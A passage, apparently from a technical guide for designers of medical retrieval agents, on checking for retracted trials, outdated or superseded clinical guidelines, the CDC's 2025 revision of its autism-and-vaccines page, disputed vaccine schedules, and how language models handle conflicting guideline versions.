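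A fabricated trial distorts the combined result by its share of the weight multiplied by the gap between its own result and the average of the honest trials. The gap here is 5.4 days, so a trial with a third of the weight moves the combined result by 1.8 days, and one with a twentieth moves it by 0.27. A fabricator can also invent a large number of patients, which makes the trial look more precise and gives it more weight.

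VITALITY found the same pattern. The odds that removing retracted trials would change the direction of the effect were 2.6 times as high in a meta-analysis of 10 trials as in one of 20 or more. The direction also changed more often for harms (11.6% of cases) than for benefits (8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them. A single bad trial can therefore greatly distort the evidence on a rare side effect, a subject that allowlists already handle poorly.

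A comparison based on many trials can still be unreliable if too much of its weight comes from unreliable trials, and one research group can supply most of that weight. The comparison of droperidol with granisetron had 19 trials, but only three remained after the retractions.

Retractions can also remove the support for a result without changing the estimate much. Avenell and colleagues describe a 2006 meta-analysis which found that vitamin K cut the odds of a hip fracture by 77% (odds ratio 0.23, interval 0.12 to 0.47). Without three of the Japanese group's trials, the odds ratio was 0.30, but the interval widened to 0.05 to 1.74, so the remaining data were compatible with either a large benefit or a substantial increase in fractures.

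### How slowly guidelines recover

The vitamin K review had included this second calculation from the start, because the three trials came from a single center and their patients had an unusually high risk of fractures. Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guideline left out the calculation. The guideline's journal version cited the review as the only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures.

Avenell and colleagues found 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited the 12 retracted fracture trials. They judged that 13 of the reviews and guidelines would probably change their findings without those trials, and couldn't tell for another eight. By 2018, only one of the 68 publications, the vitamin K review, seemed to have reassessed its evidence, and a corrected version was published.

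Several of the affected documents came from authorities. A 2007 review by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality used six of the trials, and its 2012 update used five. Four of the trials were the only evidence in a related journal article that a class of bone-strengthening drugs prevents fractures in people with Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease or a stroke. The American College of Physicians cited the same four in its guideline. All of these documents came out before the first retraction in 2016, so no one writing them could have found one.

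Telling the authors directly helps only a little. Avenell and three colleagues later tested this in a randomized trial, published in Accountability in Research. They identified 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted trials by the same Japanese group, and judged that about half would probably reach different findings without those trials. They then emailed the authors up to three times, writing only to the main contact for some publications and also to co-authors or the journal's editor for others. Authors replied for about half of the publications, but a year later only a small minority of the publications had a published notice about the problem. Emailing three authors was more likely to get a reply than emailing only the main contact, but including the editor did not increase replies.

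The best-known dispute about the consequences concerns beta-blockers, which slow the heart. In 2009, the European Society of Cardiology recommended them before surgery for many patients at risk of a heart attack. Much of the supporting evidence came from the DECREASE trials, led by Don Poldermans of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, who also chaired the committee that wrote the guideline. Erasmus dismissed him for scientific misconduct in 2011, and its investigators questioned the reliability of several of the trials. Poldermans said any errors were unintentional.

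Bouri and colleagues in London then pooled nine other trials, with about 10,500 patients, and published the result in the journal Heart. Patients who started beta-blockers before surgery were 27% more likely to die within 30 days (confidence interval 1% to 60%). In January 2014, two of the team, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, estimated in an article in the European Heart Journal that the guideline might have caused as many as 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. That journal withdrew the article soon after posting it, on the grounds that it needed peer review.

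The estimate depends on how many doctors followed the guideline and how much the risk increased. Both numbers are uncertain, and the increase in risk is barely distinguishable from zero in the data. Most of the patients were in one large trial, POISE, which gave a high dose starting a few hours before surgery. The guideline had advised starting with a low dose at least a week earlier, and its defenders argued that this would be safer. The number of deaths could therefore be far lower than 800,000, but the recommendation had lost much of its support. The society replaced it with a much weaker one in August 2014, almost three years after the dismissal.

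### A status check, step by step

A retraction check is fairly simple to build. Ordinary code should do the lookups, because a model's memory of a paper may predate its retraction. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking after the model has written its answer, since developers can't remove retracted findings from a model that has already learned them. Checking before the model reads a paper is better, as long as the agent also checks any paper the model cites from memory.

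1. **Resolve the identifier.** Find the document's DOI or PubMed number. If it has neither, search for the title, authors and year, and accept only a close match. If nothing matches, record the status as unknown, not as sound.
2. **Query the databases.** Look up the identifier in Crossref, PubMed and the Retraction Watch Database. Since each can miss a retraction, a notice in any one of them is enough.
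3. **Read the type of notice.** Retraction Watch also records corrections, reinstatements and expressions of concern, in which a journal warns readers about possible problems. If a journal has replaced the paper with a corrected version, switch to that one.
4. **Decide how to use the paper.** Drop a retracted paper as evidence. If the user asked about that paper in particular, the agent can still describe it, with the retraction stated first.
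5. **Check the references.** For a systematic review, repeat steps 1 to 3 for every trial in its meta-analyses. For a guideline, do the same for the trials and reviews behind the recommendation in question, and then for the trials in those reviews.
6. **Work out whether it matters.** If a review includes a retracted trial, recalculate the pooled result without it where the data allow. Otherwise, tell the user that part of the evidence has been retracted.
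7. **Record the date and repeat.** A paper that passed last year may fail today, so the agent should check again when it next uses the paper.

Identifiers are preferable to names in step 1 because references often contain small errors. The National Academies delayed their own report on retractions by five days because of such errors. According to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), some references gave authors the wrong first names, although the cited works were real.

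A replacement, as in step 3, differs from an ordinary retraction because the paper's main finding may survive. In 2018, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because of errors in how people were assigned to diets, and published a corrected analysis at the same time. The new version still found fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease among people on the diet. An agent that discarded the trial entirely would lose useful evidence, so it should cite the 2018 version in place of the retracted 2013 paper.

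Step 5 takes the most work. If a recommendation cites 10 reviews and each includes 20 trials, the agent has to check about 210 documents. The lookups are easy, because anyone can download the Retraction Watch data and search it locally. Finding out which trials went into a meta-analysis is harder, since the list may be in an appendix or a figure. Even with careful human readers, Xu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce about 5% of the meta-analyses they tried, often because the reviews did not fully report their data or methods. An agent could save effort by doing the full check once for each guideline and storing the result.

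In the cases above, steps 1 to 4 would have caught the retracted Cureus article. Step 5 would have caught the fracture trials in the American guideline, but only after journals retracted them. No step would have caught DECREASE in time, because the journals had not yet retracted the main trials when the society changed its recommendation.

### What the check misses

A retraction check can only catch papers that already have a notice in the databases. Retraction typically comes about two years after publication, and until then the paper passes the check. An agent that prefers new research will therefore encounter many of the worst papers it reads before they are retracted.

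Most unreliable papers never appear in retraction databases. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a commentary from the University of Regensburg, puts retractions at 0.02–0.04% of all articles, and around 0.2% at today's rates. It compares this with estimates that 40% to more than 80% of the unretracted literature is unreliable. Those estimates depend heavily on what counts as unreliable, and a finding that others couldn't reproduce is much less serious than an invented trial. But even if only 2% of papers were unreliable, at least nine in ten of those would pass a retraction check.

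Expressions of concern fill little of this gap. *Beyond retractions* notes that journals apply them inconsistently. An agent can therefore infer little from the absence of one, but it should still take seriously any it finds.

Careful readers can sometimes do much better than the databases. Avenell and colleagues found that two systematic reviews had left out data from the fracture trials because of existing doubts or poor quality. A third listed two of the trials as awaiting assessment while its authors waited for answers about the data. One group's doubts went back to 2006, ten years before the first retraction. An agent could look for similar warnings, such as a review's explanation for excluding a trial, or critical comments on a public forum. But anyone can post such comments, including a competitor who wants to discredit a sound trial, so they are a better reason to look for other evidence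 than to discard the paper.

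## Outdated guidelines

A guideline can go out of date even if every trial behind it is sound and no journal has retracted anything. The organization that wrote it may take years to respond to new research, and until it does, the guideline passes both the allowlist and the retraction check. Once a new version is out, the old one often stays online at an address that the allowlist still admits.

### How a guideline ages

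A guideline is already somewhat old when it comes out, because its authors search the literature long before they publish. Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025), in *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, looked at 49 plain-language versions of German guidelines and their source guidelines. The median time from literature search to publication was 25 months for the guidelines and 36 months for the patient versions, and the longest for a patient version was 83 months. Most of the six people they interviewed, who all work on patient versions, still considered them up to date. An agent answering a parent may well retrieve a patient version, since its wording is closer to the question.

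After a guideline is published, somebody has to watch for new evidence. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England and Wales, calls this surveillance. According to NICE's *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate*, its staff look for research that contradicts, reinforces or clarifies a recommendation, as well as new treatments and changes in policy, law or cost. They have more than 350 guidelines to check.

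Most new research does not change a guideline's recommendations. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim, 2006) describes a project that monitored 20 cancer guidelines for a year and found 80 relevant pieces of new evidence. Of these, 61 supported the existing recommendations and 19 contributed to changes in six guidelines. A new study on a topic is therefore weak evidence that the guideline is wrong.

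Updating a guideline takes time and money. A 2011 Dutch guideline on minimally invasive surgery was due for an update after five years, but work didn't begin until 2019, and the new version came out in 2021. *Efficiency based updating of evidence based surgical guidelines* attributes the delay mainly to limited resources and other priorities. *Factors Associated with the Quality and Transparency of National Guidelines* found that only seven of 74 Croatian guidelines mentioned a future update, and only one had been updated. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, excluded more guidelines for going ten years without an update than for any other reason.

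### Where old versions go

Organizations differ a lot in what they do with a guideline they no longer stand behind. Larkin, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Retiring a clinical guideline*, reviewed 16 handbooks for guideline writers, of which only seven covered how to label, announce or archive retired guidelines. Five of the approaches would look quite different to an agent:

| Organization | What it does with a retired guideline | What an agent could find |
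|---|---|---|
| Association of Scientific Medical Societies in Germany | Removes it from the site completely | Nothing |
| Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network | Removes the text and lists the guideline as withdrawn, with the reason | The status without the text |
| American College of Physicians | Moves it to a section for inactive guidance | The full text in a labelled section |
| Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (draft handbook) | Archives it with a notice inside the front cover | The full text, with a warning on one page |
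| American Society for Radiation Oncology | Leaves it in place and publishes a short article about its status | The full text at the original address |

An agent that retrieves only a later part of a document would miss a notice inside the front cover, just as it would miss a preprint notice at the top of a page.

Even an official status label can be misleading. When the US Preventive Services Task Force drops a topic, its website normally keeps listing the topic as "active" until at least five years after the original recommendation. A topic dropped two years after its recommendation could therefore be listed as "active" for three more.

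An organization that removes outdated guidelines from its own site also has no control over copies elsewhere. Many societies publish their guidelines as journal articles, and PubMed Central keeps the old articles alongside the new ones, so an allowlist that includes the archive admits both. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted 721 differences from pairs of old and new guidelines that were both available there in full text.

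### Superseded and overtaken guidelines

Not every outdated guideline is superseded. A guideline can also be overtaken, which means that it is still the latest version but newer evidence no longer supports what it recommends. The two conditions are independent of each other:

| | The recommendation still fits the evidence | The evidence has moved on |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest version** | Safe to use | Overtaken |
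| **Replaced version** | Superseded, but still right on this point | Superseded and wrong |

One of Guan and colleagues' examples concerns patients with rectal cancer whose tumor has disappeared after initial treatment. In 2021, a group of Spanish cancer societies reserved "watch and wait" (monitoring the patient instead of operating) for clinical trials and a few selected patients. In 2025, the same group recommended presenting it to these patients as an option, because results were comparable to those of surgery. The 2025 version superseded the 2021 one, which had presumably been overtaken by the evidence just before then, while it was still the group's latest guidance.

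Superseded guidelines are often still right on a given point. *Durability of cardiology clinical practice guidelines varies with level of evidence*, from the news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarizes a study of 619 recommendations by two American heart associations. The associations kept 80% of them in the next version. An agent using the old guidelines would have given the current advice most of the time, so a small test could easily miss that the guidelines were outdated.

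An agent can find out whether a guideline has been superseded by looking for a later version. An overtaken guideline has no later version, so the agent has to look for newer research instead.

### How long guidelines stay valid

The best-known estimate is from Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, who assessed 17 guidelines that the US agency had published in the 1990s. They searched for newer evidence and surveyed the experts who had written the guidelines. According to AHRQ (2002), the agency's own summary, seven guidelines were obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on depression and heart failure. Six needed additions and three were still valid. (The summary does not classify the remaining one.)

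Shekelle and colleagues estimated that 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and that half were outdated after 5.8 years (95% interval 5.0 to 6.6). They recommended reassessing every guideline after three years.

These two figures show how the risk changes with age. If guidelines went out of date at a constant rate, the share still valid after *t* years would be:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/5.8)

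This gives 65% at 3.6 years, far below the 90% that the researchers estimated. The risk must therefore have been low at first and risen later. A Weibull curve, a standard formula for lifetimes, allows for this:

S(t) = exp(−(t/6.36)^3.95)

The exponent of 3.95 sets how quickly the risk rises, and an exponent of 1 would make it constant.

| Years since publication | Still valid, constant risk | Still valid, rising risk |
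|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 95% |
| 3.6 | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 55% | 68% |
| 5.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.2 | 42% | 20% |

On the rising curve, a guideline still valid after three years has about a 10% chance of going out of date in the next year, while one still valid after six years has about a 49% chance.

The curve is only an illustration. It has two parameters, so it would fit any two points like these exactly, and the fit isn't evidence that guidelines age this way. The points are also uncertain because they come from just 17 guidelines. Moving the median to the lower or upper end of its interval, with the 3.6-year point unchanged, would change the share still valid at five years from 68% to 50% or 75%.

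Later data from NICE are consistent with this. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis in which NICE guidelines had a median lifespan of 60 months. About 86% were still up to date after three years, compared with the 66% expected if guidelines went out of date at a constant rate.

Individual recommendations seem to age differently. Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, used a sample of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke. After about four years, 25 of them (22%) potentially needed updating. The share still valid fell to 92% after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four, with the largest drop in the first year.

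The difference may come from how the researchers counted. In the Spanish study, one new trial or review that could affect a recommendation was enough for it to count as outdated, even if only the quality of the evidence changed. If a guideline had 20 recommendations that aged independently at the Spanish rate, the chance that all 20 were still valid after four years would be under 1%. Experts presumably call a guideline outdated only when an important recommendation fails or several smaller ones do. If it takes several failures, the guideline's risk of becoming outdated starts low and rises, even if each recommendation ages at a steady rate.

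An agent usually quotes one recommendation, so the Spanish figures are probably more relevant, and they show that a recent guideline is not necessarily up to date. They count time from the literature search rather than publication. If the German delay of 25 months applied to these guidelines, about one recommendation in seven could need updating on the day it was published. The true share may well be lower, because this estimate combines data from two countries and authors can add important studies published after the search.

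### A new date on old text

*Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) compared nine partially updated NICE guidelines with the originals and found a median gap of 7.2 years, with a range of 4.3 to 9 years. On the curve above, only about 20% of guidelines would still be valid at 7.2 years, though that curve describes American guidelines from the 1990s. NICE also chose which guidelines to update, so these nine may not be representative of the ones it left unchanged.

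In the new versions, 62% of the recommendations had not been through a new evidence review, which is the more important finding for an agent. The updated fertility guideline, for example, is dated 2013, but a recommendation that NICE did not review for it could rest on the evidence behind the 2004 version.

Reviewers can sensibly leave most of a guideline alone if they concentrate on the parts most likely to have changed. NICE seems to have chosen what to review fairly well. Of the 105 old recommendations that it reviewed and either replaced or left unchanged, it replaced 78. For instance, the 2004 fertility guideline named two hormones that could support a pregnancy after IVF, but the 2013 version recommended only one, progesterone, because of new evidence.

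But readers could not always tell what had changed. NICE had amended, deleted or replaced 296 recommendations, and the new guidelines recorded 56% of these changes and explained 27%. Some guidelines put labels such as "new 2013" beside individual recommendations. An agent should read these labels where they exist, because they are much more informative than the date on the cover.

### Living guidelines

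A living guideline is one that its authors monitor continuously and update one recommendation at a time. NICE did this for COVID-19. Its staff searched for new evidence every week, checked on relevant trials every month, and published changes an average of 29 days after deciding an update was needed.

McFarlane and colleagues followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 of these guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments such as breathing support. Some of these changes had little to do with medical evidence. More than half of the recommendations covered how to organize services, and NICE often withdrew those. Other changes were small edits for clarity. COVID-19 was a new disease with an unusual amount of research, so recommendations on most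 other subjects probably last longer.

Living guidelines correct official advice sooner, but they make saved copies go out of date faster. NICE updated or withdrew its COVID-19 drug recommendations at a rate of nearly 6% a month. An agent with a three-month-old copy would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of quoting a drug recommendation that NICE had already changed.

Researchers often use fixed copies to make experiments repeatable. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers questions using a copy of NICE guidelines from July 16, 2025. If a hospital still ran such a system on that copy in December 2026, every answer would come from text nearly 17 months old, though each citation would still correctly name NICE.

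### How language models handle old versions

Guan and colleagues built TempoMed-Bench to test whether models can identify the current version of a guideline. They collected more than 20,000 guideline articles from PubMed Central and arranged them into 3,411 histories, each tracing one organization's guidelines on one topic. They used a language model to find recommendations that had clearly changed, had another model check the results, and turned 721 of the changes into multiple-choice questions.

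Each question describes a patient and names an organization and a year. One patient is a Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she is obese under its 2024 guideline, because her waist measurement confirms excess fat. The options are the current answer, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

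Without any search tools, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose one of the other two wrong answers only 2.9% of the time, so most of its wrong answers had once been correct. A reader who checked such an answer could easily find a real guideline that supports it.

The models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training data because fewer people have written about them yet. If so, a model may give outdated advice even when the guideline changed well before its cutoff.

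They then gave two models access to search through ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that let a model use biomedical databases and other tools. The paper summarizes the effect as −3.15% to 14.14%. These are changes in percentage points, and the two extremes come from different kinds of question:

| Model and tools | Correct on the latest version | Correct on an older version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no tools | 78.1% | 27.4% |
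| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% (−1.2) | 30.9% (+3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% (+1.1) | 29.6% (+2.2) |
| GPT-5, no tools | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% (+5.6) | 51.9% (+14.1) |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% (−3.2) | 43.6% (+5.9) |

(GPT-5's score without tools is higher here than in the main test, which also used versions of each question with the options rearranged.)

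The models improved most on questions about what an older guideline had recommended, where they had little prior knowledge and the most room to improve. Performance fell most on questions about the latest version, the one most users ask about.

Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the documents the tools retrieved. One question was about a 2022 guideline from two Spanish societies on a type of digestive tumor. The tools found the right guideline, but a web search also returned a 2023 guideline from one of the same societies and a European one, and the model answered incorrectly. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the extra documents and asking again. An allowlist of medical societies and journals would have let several of the extra documents through.

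Models can also make mistakes when they have the right document. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changed recommendations from the same guideline histories. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to give the updated advice. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases, but its answer included the whole change in only 77.9%. Its other answers left something out, such as a condition on which patients should get the treatment.

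GPT-5.6 Sol gave clinically correct answers 91.6% of the time. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically wrong.

Telling a model to prefer the new evidence helped a little. With this instruction, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept outdated content in 4.3% of its answers, down from 5.9%, and its clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that included the whole change hardly moved. Zeng and colleagues did not test giving the models the new guideline alone, but it seems sensible for an agent to leave out the old recommendation unless the user wants to know what changed.

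### A date and version check

The check has to establish which version a document is and how old the evidence behind it is:

1. **Identify the document.** Record the organization, the topic, the patients it covers and the edition. Edition names need care. The Korean society's 2024 guideline came out in a journal in 2025. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network numbers its versions afresh each year, so its thyroid cancer guideline "Version 5.2024" is older than "Version 1.2025". According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 version added advice about starting with radiotherapy or drugs for some fast-growing cancers. Software that sorted by version number would miss it.
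2. **Find the latest edition.** Look it up in the organization's own list of guidelines, since an old copy in an archive may not mention its replacement. Also look for a withdrawal or an expiry rule. The American College of Physicians, for example, treats its guidelines as invalid after five years even if it has not replaced them. If there is no list, record the status as unknown.
3. **Check what the new edition replaces.** It may cover only some of the old topics or patients and leave the rest of the old edition in force.
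4. **Date the evidence.** Find when the authors last searched the literature for this particular recommendation. If the guideline doesn't give a date, assume that the search ended about two years before publication.
5. **Search for newer evidence.** Do this if the last search was more than about three years ago, or sooner for a fast-moving subject. Look for large trials and systematic reviews published since then.
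6. **Match the version to the question.** Use the latest edition for current advice. For a question about past care, use the edition in force at the time.
7. **Give the date in the answer and set a time to check again.** For a living guideline, the agent should open the live page every time.

Steps 1 to 3 detect superseded guidelines, and steps 4 and 5 detect overtaken ones. Step 5 is the hardest to do well, and a strict allowlist can hinder it. In a 2015 study, Martínez García and colleagues compared ways of finding the 69 new studies that could have changed the Spanish recommendations. A full search returned 39,136 references. A simpler search, mostly of PubMed, returned about a third as many and still found 62 of the 69. A database of selected articles from more than 120 journals found only 18, mostly because the others were in journals it didn't cover. An agent limited to a short list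 of good journals could miss most of the evidence that a guideline is out of date.

An agent that finds newer evidence should report the official recommendation and its date, then mention the newer study and how it differs. It should not rewrite the recommendation on its own. In the cancer project described earlier, about three quarters of the new evidence supported the existing advice, and a single trial is often a poor reason to overrule a panel that weighed dozens.

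Rejecting every guideline over a certain age would be simpler, but it would discard a lot of good advice. On the illustrative curve, about two thirds of guidelines are still valid after five years. A three-year limit would let through very few outdated guidelines, but 95% of the guidelines it rejected at three years old would still be valid. Age is therefore a better reason to run step 5 than to reject the guideline.

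Preferring the newest document is reasonable when choosing between two editions of the same guideline, but it works badly across different documents because a later publication date does not guarantee later evidence. Suppose one society publishes a guideline in June 2026 based on a literature search that ended in May 2024, and another published its own in January 2026 based on a search that ended in October 2025. The January guideline covers 17 more months of research. A patient version can cause the same problem, since it usually comes out after the guideline it summarizes and could look like an update.

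The newest document may also be the wrong one for the question. A 2026 guideline for adults does not replace a 2023 one for children, and a draft for public comment does not replace the version in force. In the Spanish tumor case, the question was about a 2022 guideline, so the newer 2023 guideline was the wrong one to use. An organization can also issue a new version without new evidence, and the older version may then be more reliable.

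## Authorities that reverse themselves or disagree

The CDC's page *Autism and Vaccines* became less reliable when the agency revised it on November 19, 2025. The agency had previously stated there that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, and that "No links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). In the new version, it called the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research had not ruled out a link with the vaccines babies receive. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

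### A reversal without new evidence

The new text justifies the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, described the update as part of a commitment to "gold standard science". But according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees had devised the change without the CDC's specialists, whom the agency had always consulted before. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered the change himself.

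The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is strong. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, by researchers in seven countries, covering more than 5.6 million people. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* cites a 2019 study of more than 657,000 children that found no tie between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, said she would not trust the agency's information on autism.

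The statement that studies "have not ruled out" a link is hard to refute, because no study could rule one out completely. A study can show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size, and more data can reduce that size but never to zero. By the same standard, the CDC could not say of any food or medicine that it does not cause autism.

The new text does point to a real gap in the evidence, since reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But the CDC acknowledges on the same page that major reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with a high strength of evidence.

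The CDC's own account doesn't support the accusation that authorities ignored contrary studies. According to the CDC, reviewers in 2012 examined a study that had found an association, but discounted it because it relied on a passive reporting system and had no unvaccinated comparison group. Reviewers in 2014 considered a study that linked autism to early hepatitis B vaccination and judged the evidence insufficient.

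A large Danish study of aluminum in vaccines reported no increased risk of developmental disorders, but the CDC also singles out one of its subgroup results, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminum among children born between 2007 and 2018. Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find results like this by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold.

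The page is harder for an agent to judge than a planted comment because its references are real and its publisher is official. An agent that reads the whole page carefully might notice the problems, but one that retrieves an 800-character piece could easily get only the summary at the top.

Checking for a newer version makes the problem worse, because the agent then discards the better text. An agent working from a copy saved in October 2025 would have given the right answer. One warning sign is that the four reviews summarized in the new text came out between 1991 and 2021, so all were available while the CDC still said there was no link. Another is that the CDC's specialists had no part in the change, but an agent would have to learn that from news sites, which a strict medical allowlist excludes.

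For a while, an agent could have found both positions on federal sites. CBS News reported that other health agency pages about autism and vaccines had not changed by early the next afternoon. Even the revised page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk added. A footnote attributed this to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who had backed Kennedy's confirmation. Software that separates a heading from its footnote could therefore quote the CDC in support of either position.

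The CDC has since revised the page again without withdrawing its main claim. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that the updated page still called the old statement not evidence-based. A September 2026 copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* keeps the heading and the asterisk, but the footnote no longer mentions the senator. On that page, the CDC promises to add the results of a new HHS assessment of the causes of autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that, as of August, Kennedy's research effort had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year.

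### Rival vaccine schedules

The CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics also disagree about which vaccines children should get. In January 2026, the CDC announced a schedule that covers 11 diseases for all children, down from 17. The academy's schedule covers 18.

The federal position has been in dispute ever since:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The CDC announces the shorter schedule |
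| March 16 | A federal judge blocks it |
| May | The administration appeals |
| August 10 | President Trump orders the CDC to align with an assessment that calls for fewer childhood vaccines |
| September | A judge in California lets a group of states proceed with their own challenge |

*Federal Judge Blocks Changes To Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (News Radio 1410 WDOV, 2026) dates the ruling to March. It came in a lawsuit by the academy and other groups, who argued that officials had broken the law on how agencies make decisions, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The ruling is therefore good evidence of which schedule was in force but weak evidence of which is medically better.

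CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* covers the August order. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that the order also calls on parents and doctors to space vaccines out. The administration was still working to implement the order a week later, so an agent should not have treated it as a finished schedule. The September decision, described in Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*, let the states' case continue without settling it.

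An agent that saved a copy of the schedule in January would have had an outdated version by March. Checking the CDC's site again might not have been enough, because a court can halt a recommendation while its text stays online. None of the six sites on the sample allowlist from the first section belongs to a court or a news organization. For a document under legal challenge, the agent needs at least one source that reports on its legal status, even if that source would be a poor guide to medicine.

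The autism page addresses a question of fact, whether vaccines cause autism, but a vaccine schedule also involves judgments about costs, risks and the health system that has to deliver it. Techdirt notes that the January schedule imitated Denmark's, and reports a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free universal healthcare and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. The same evidence could therefore support a short schedule in Denmark and a longer one in the United States.

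*Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians now say they can't direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are creating their own material. The maintainer of an allowlist faces a similar decision. Removing the CDC would also remove its pages on hundreds of other subjects. The maintainer could exclude only the vaccine pages if they have their own URL path and the search tool can filter by path. But an agent without those pages couldn't tell a parent what the federal schedule is, which may matter for other reasons, such as insurance.

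### One trial, two judgments

Authorities can also disagree when they have the same data and nobody has ordered them to change their positions. Chen (2026), in *ARCagent*, gives the example of myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. A British trial called PACE, published in 2011, compared several treatments for it, including cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking therapy, and graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in fixed steps.

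In 2021, NICE advised against graded exercise for ME/CFS and against CBT as a primary treatment, reversing its 2007 guideline. It was concerned about reports of harm and the unproven theory that patients are ill partly because they are out of condition. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses medical evidence, appraised the same trial differently. Its 2023 report found a short-term benefit from CBT. According to Chen's system, the report also found low-certainty evidence that structured activity helps some patients in the short term.

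The dispute is about how to read an old trial, so a search for newer evidence would not settle it. Two panels can accept the same numbers but disagree about, for instance, how far to trust patients' own ratings of their improvement or how much weight to give reports of harm.

NICE and IQWiG also disagree a little less than it seems, because NICE was writing recommendations for doctors while IQWiG was summarizing the state of knowledge. A guideline panel can decide not to recommend a treatment as the main one even if it has a modest short-term benefit. An agent that reduced the two documents to "for" and "against" would miss this distinction.

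### What an agent does with a disagreement

Suppose a patient who had a heart transplant three months ago asks when international travel is safe. In Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, the answer might be three, six or twelve months, depending on which hospital's handbook the agent retrieves. The agent can handle this in three ways:

- **Use one source.** It finds one handbook and answers "six months", and the patient never learns that other hospitals disagree.
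- **Blend them.** It answers "about seven months", the average of the three, which none of the hospitals recommends.
- **Report the disagreement.** It gives each waiting period and names the hospital that recommends it.

The first is probably the most common, because it can happen without the agent seeing a conflict. A search tool that returns only the few best-matching passages may return passages from just one side.

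In *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026), the same researchers, Li, Padman and Krishnan, used a benchmark called TransplantQA to measure how often such sources disagree. They took 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centers and 1,115 questions from patient forums, medical organizations and similar sources. They tested 311 general questions on every handbook, and the other 804 only on handbooks for the relevant organ. A language model answered each question from one handbook at a time, then compared the answers in pairs.

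This produced 1,772,261 pairs. In 91.1% of them, at least one handbook did not answer the question. The other 156,876 pairs divided as follows:

| Relationship between the two answers | Pairs | Share |
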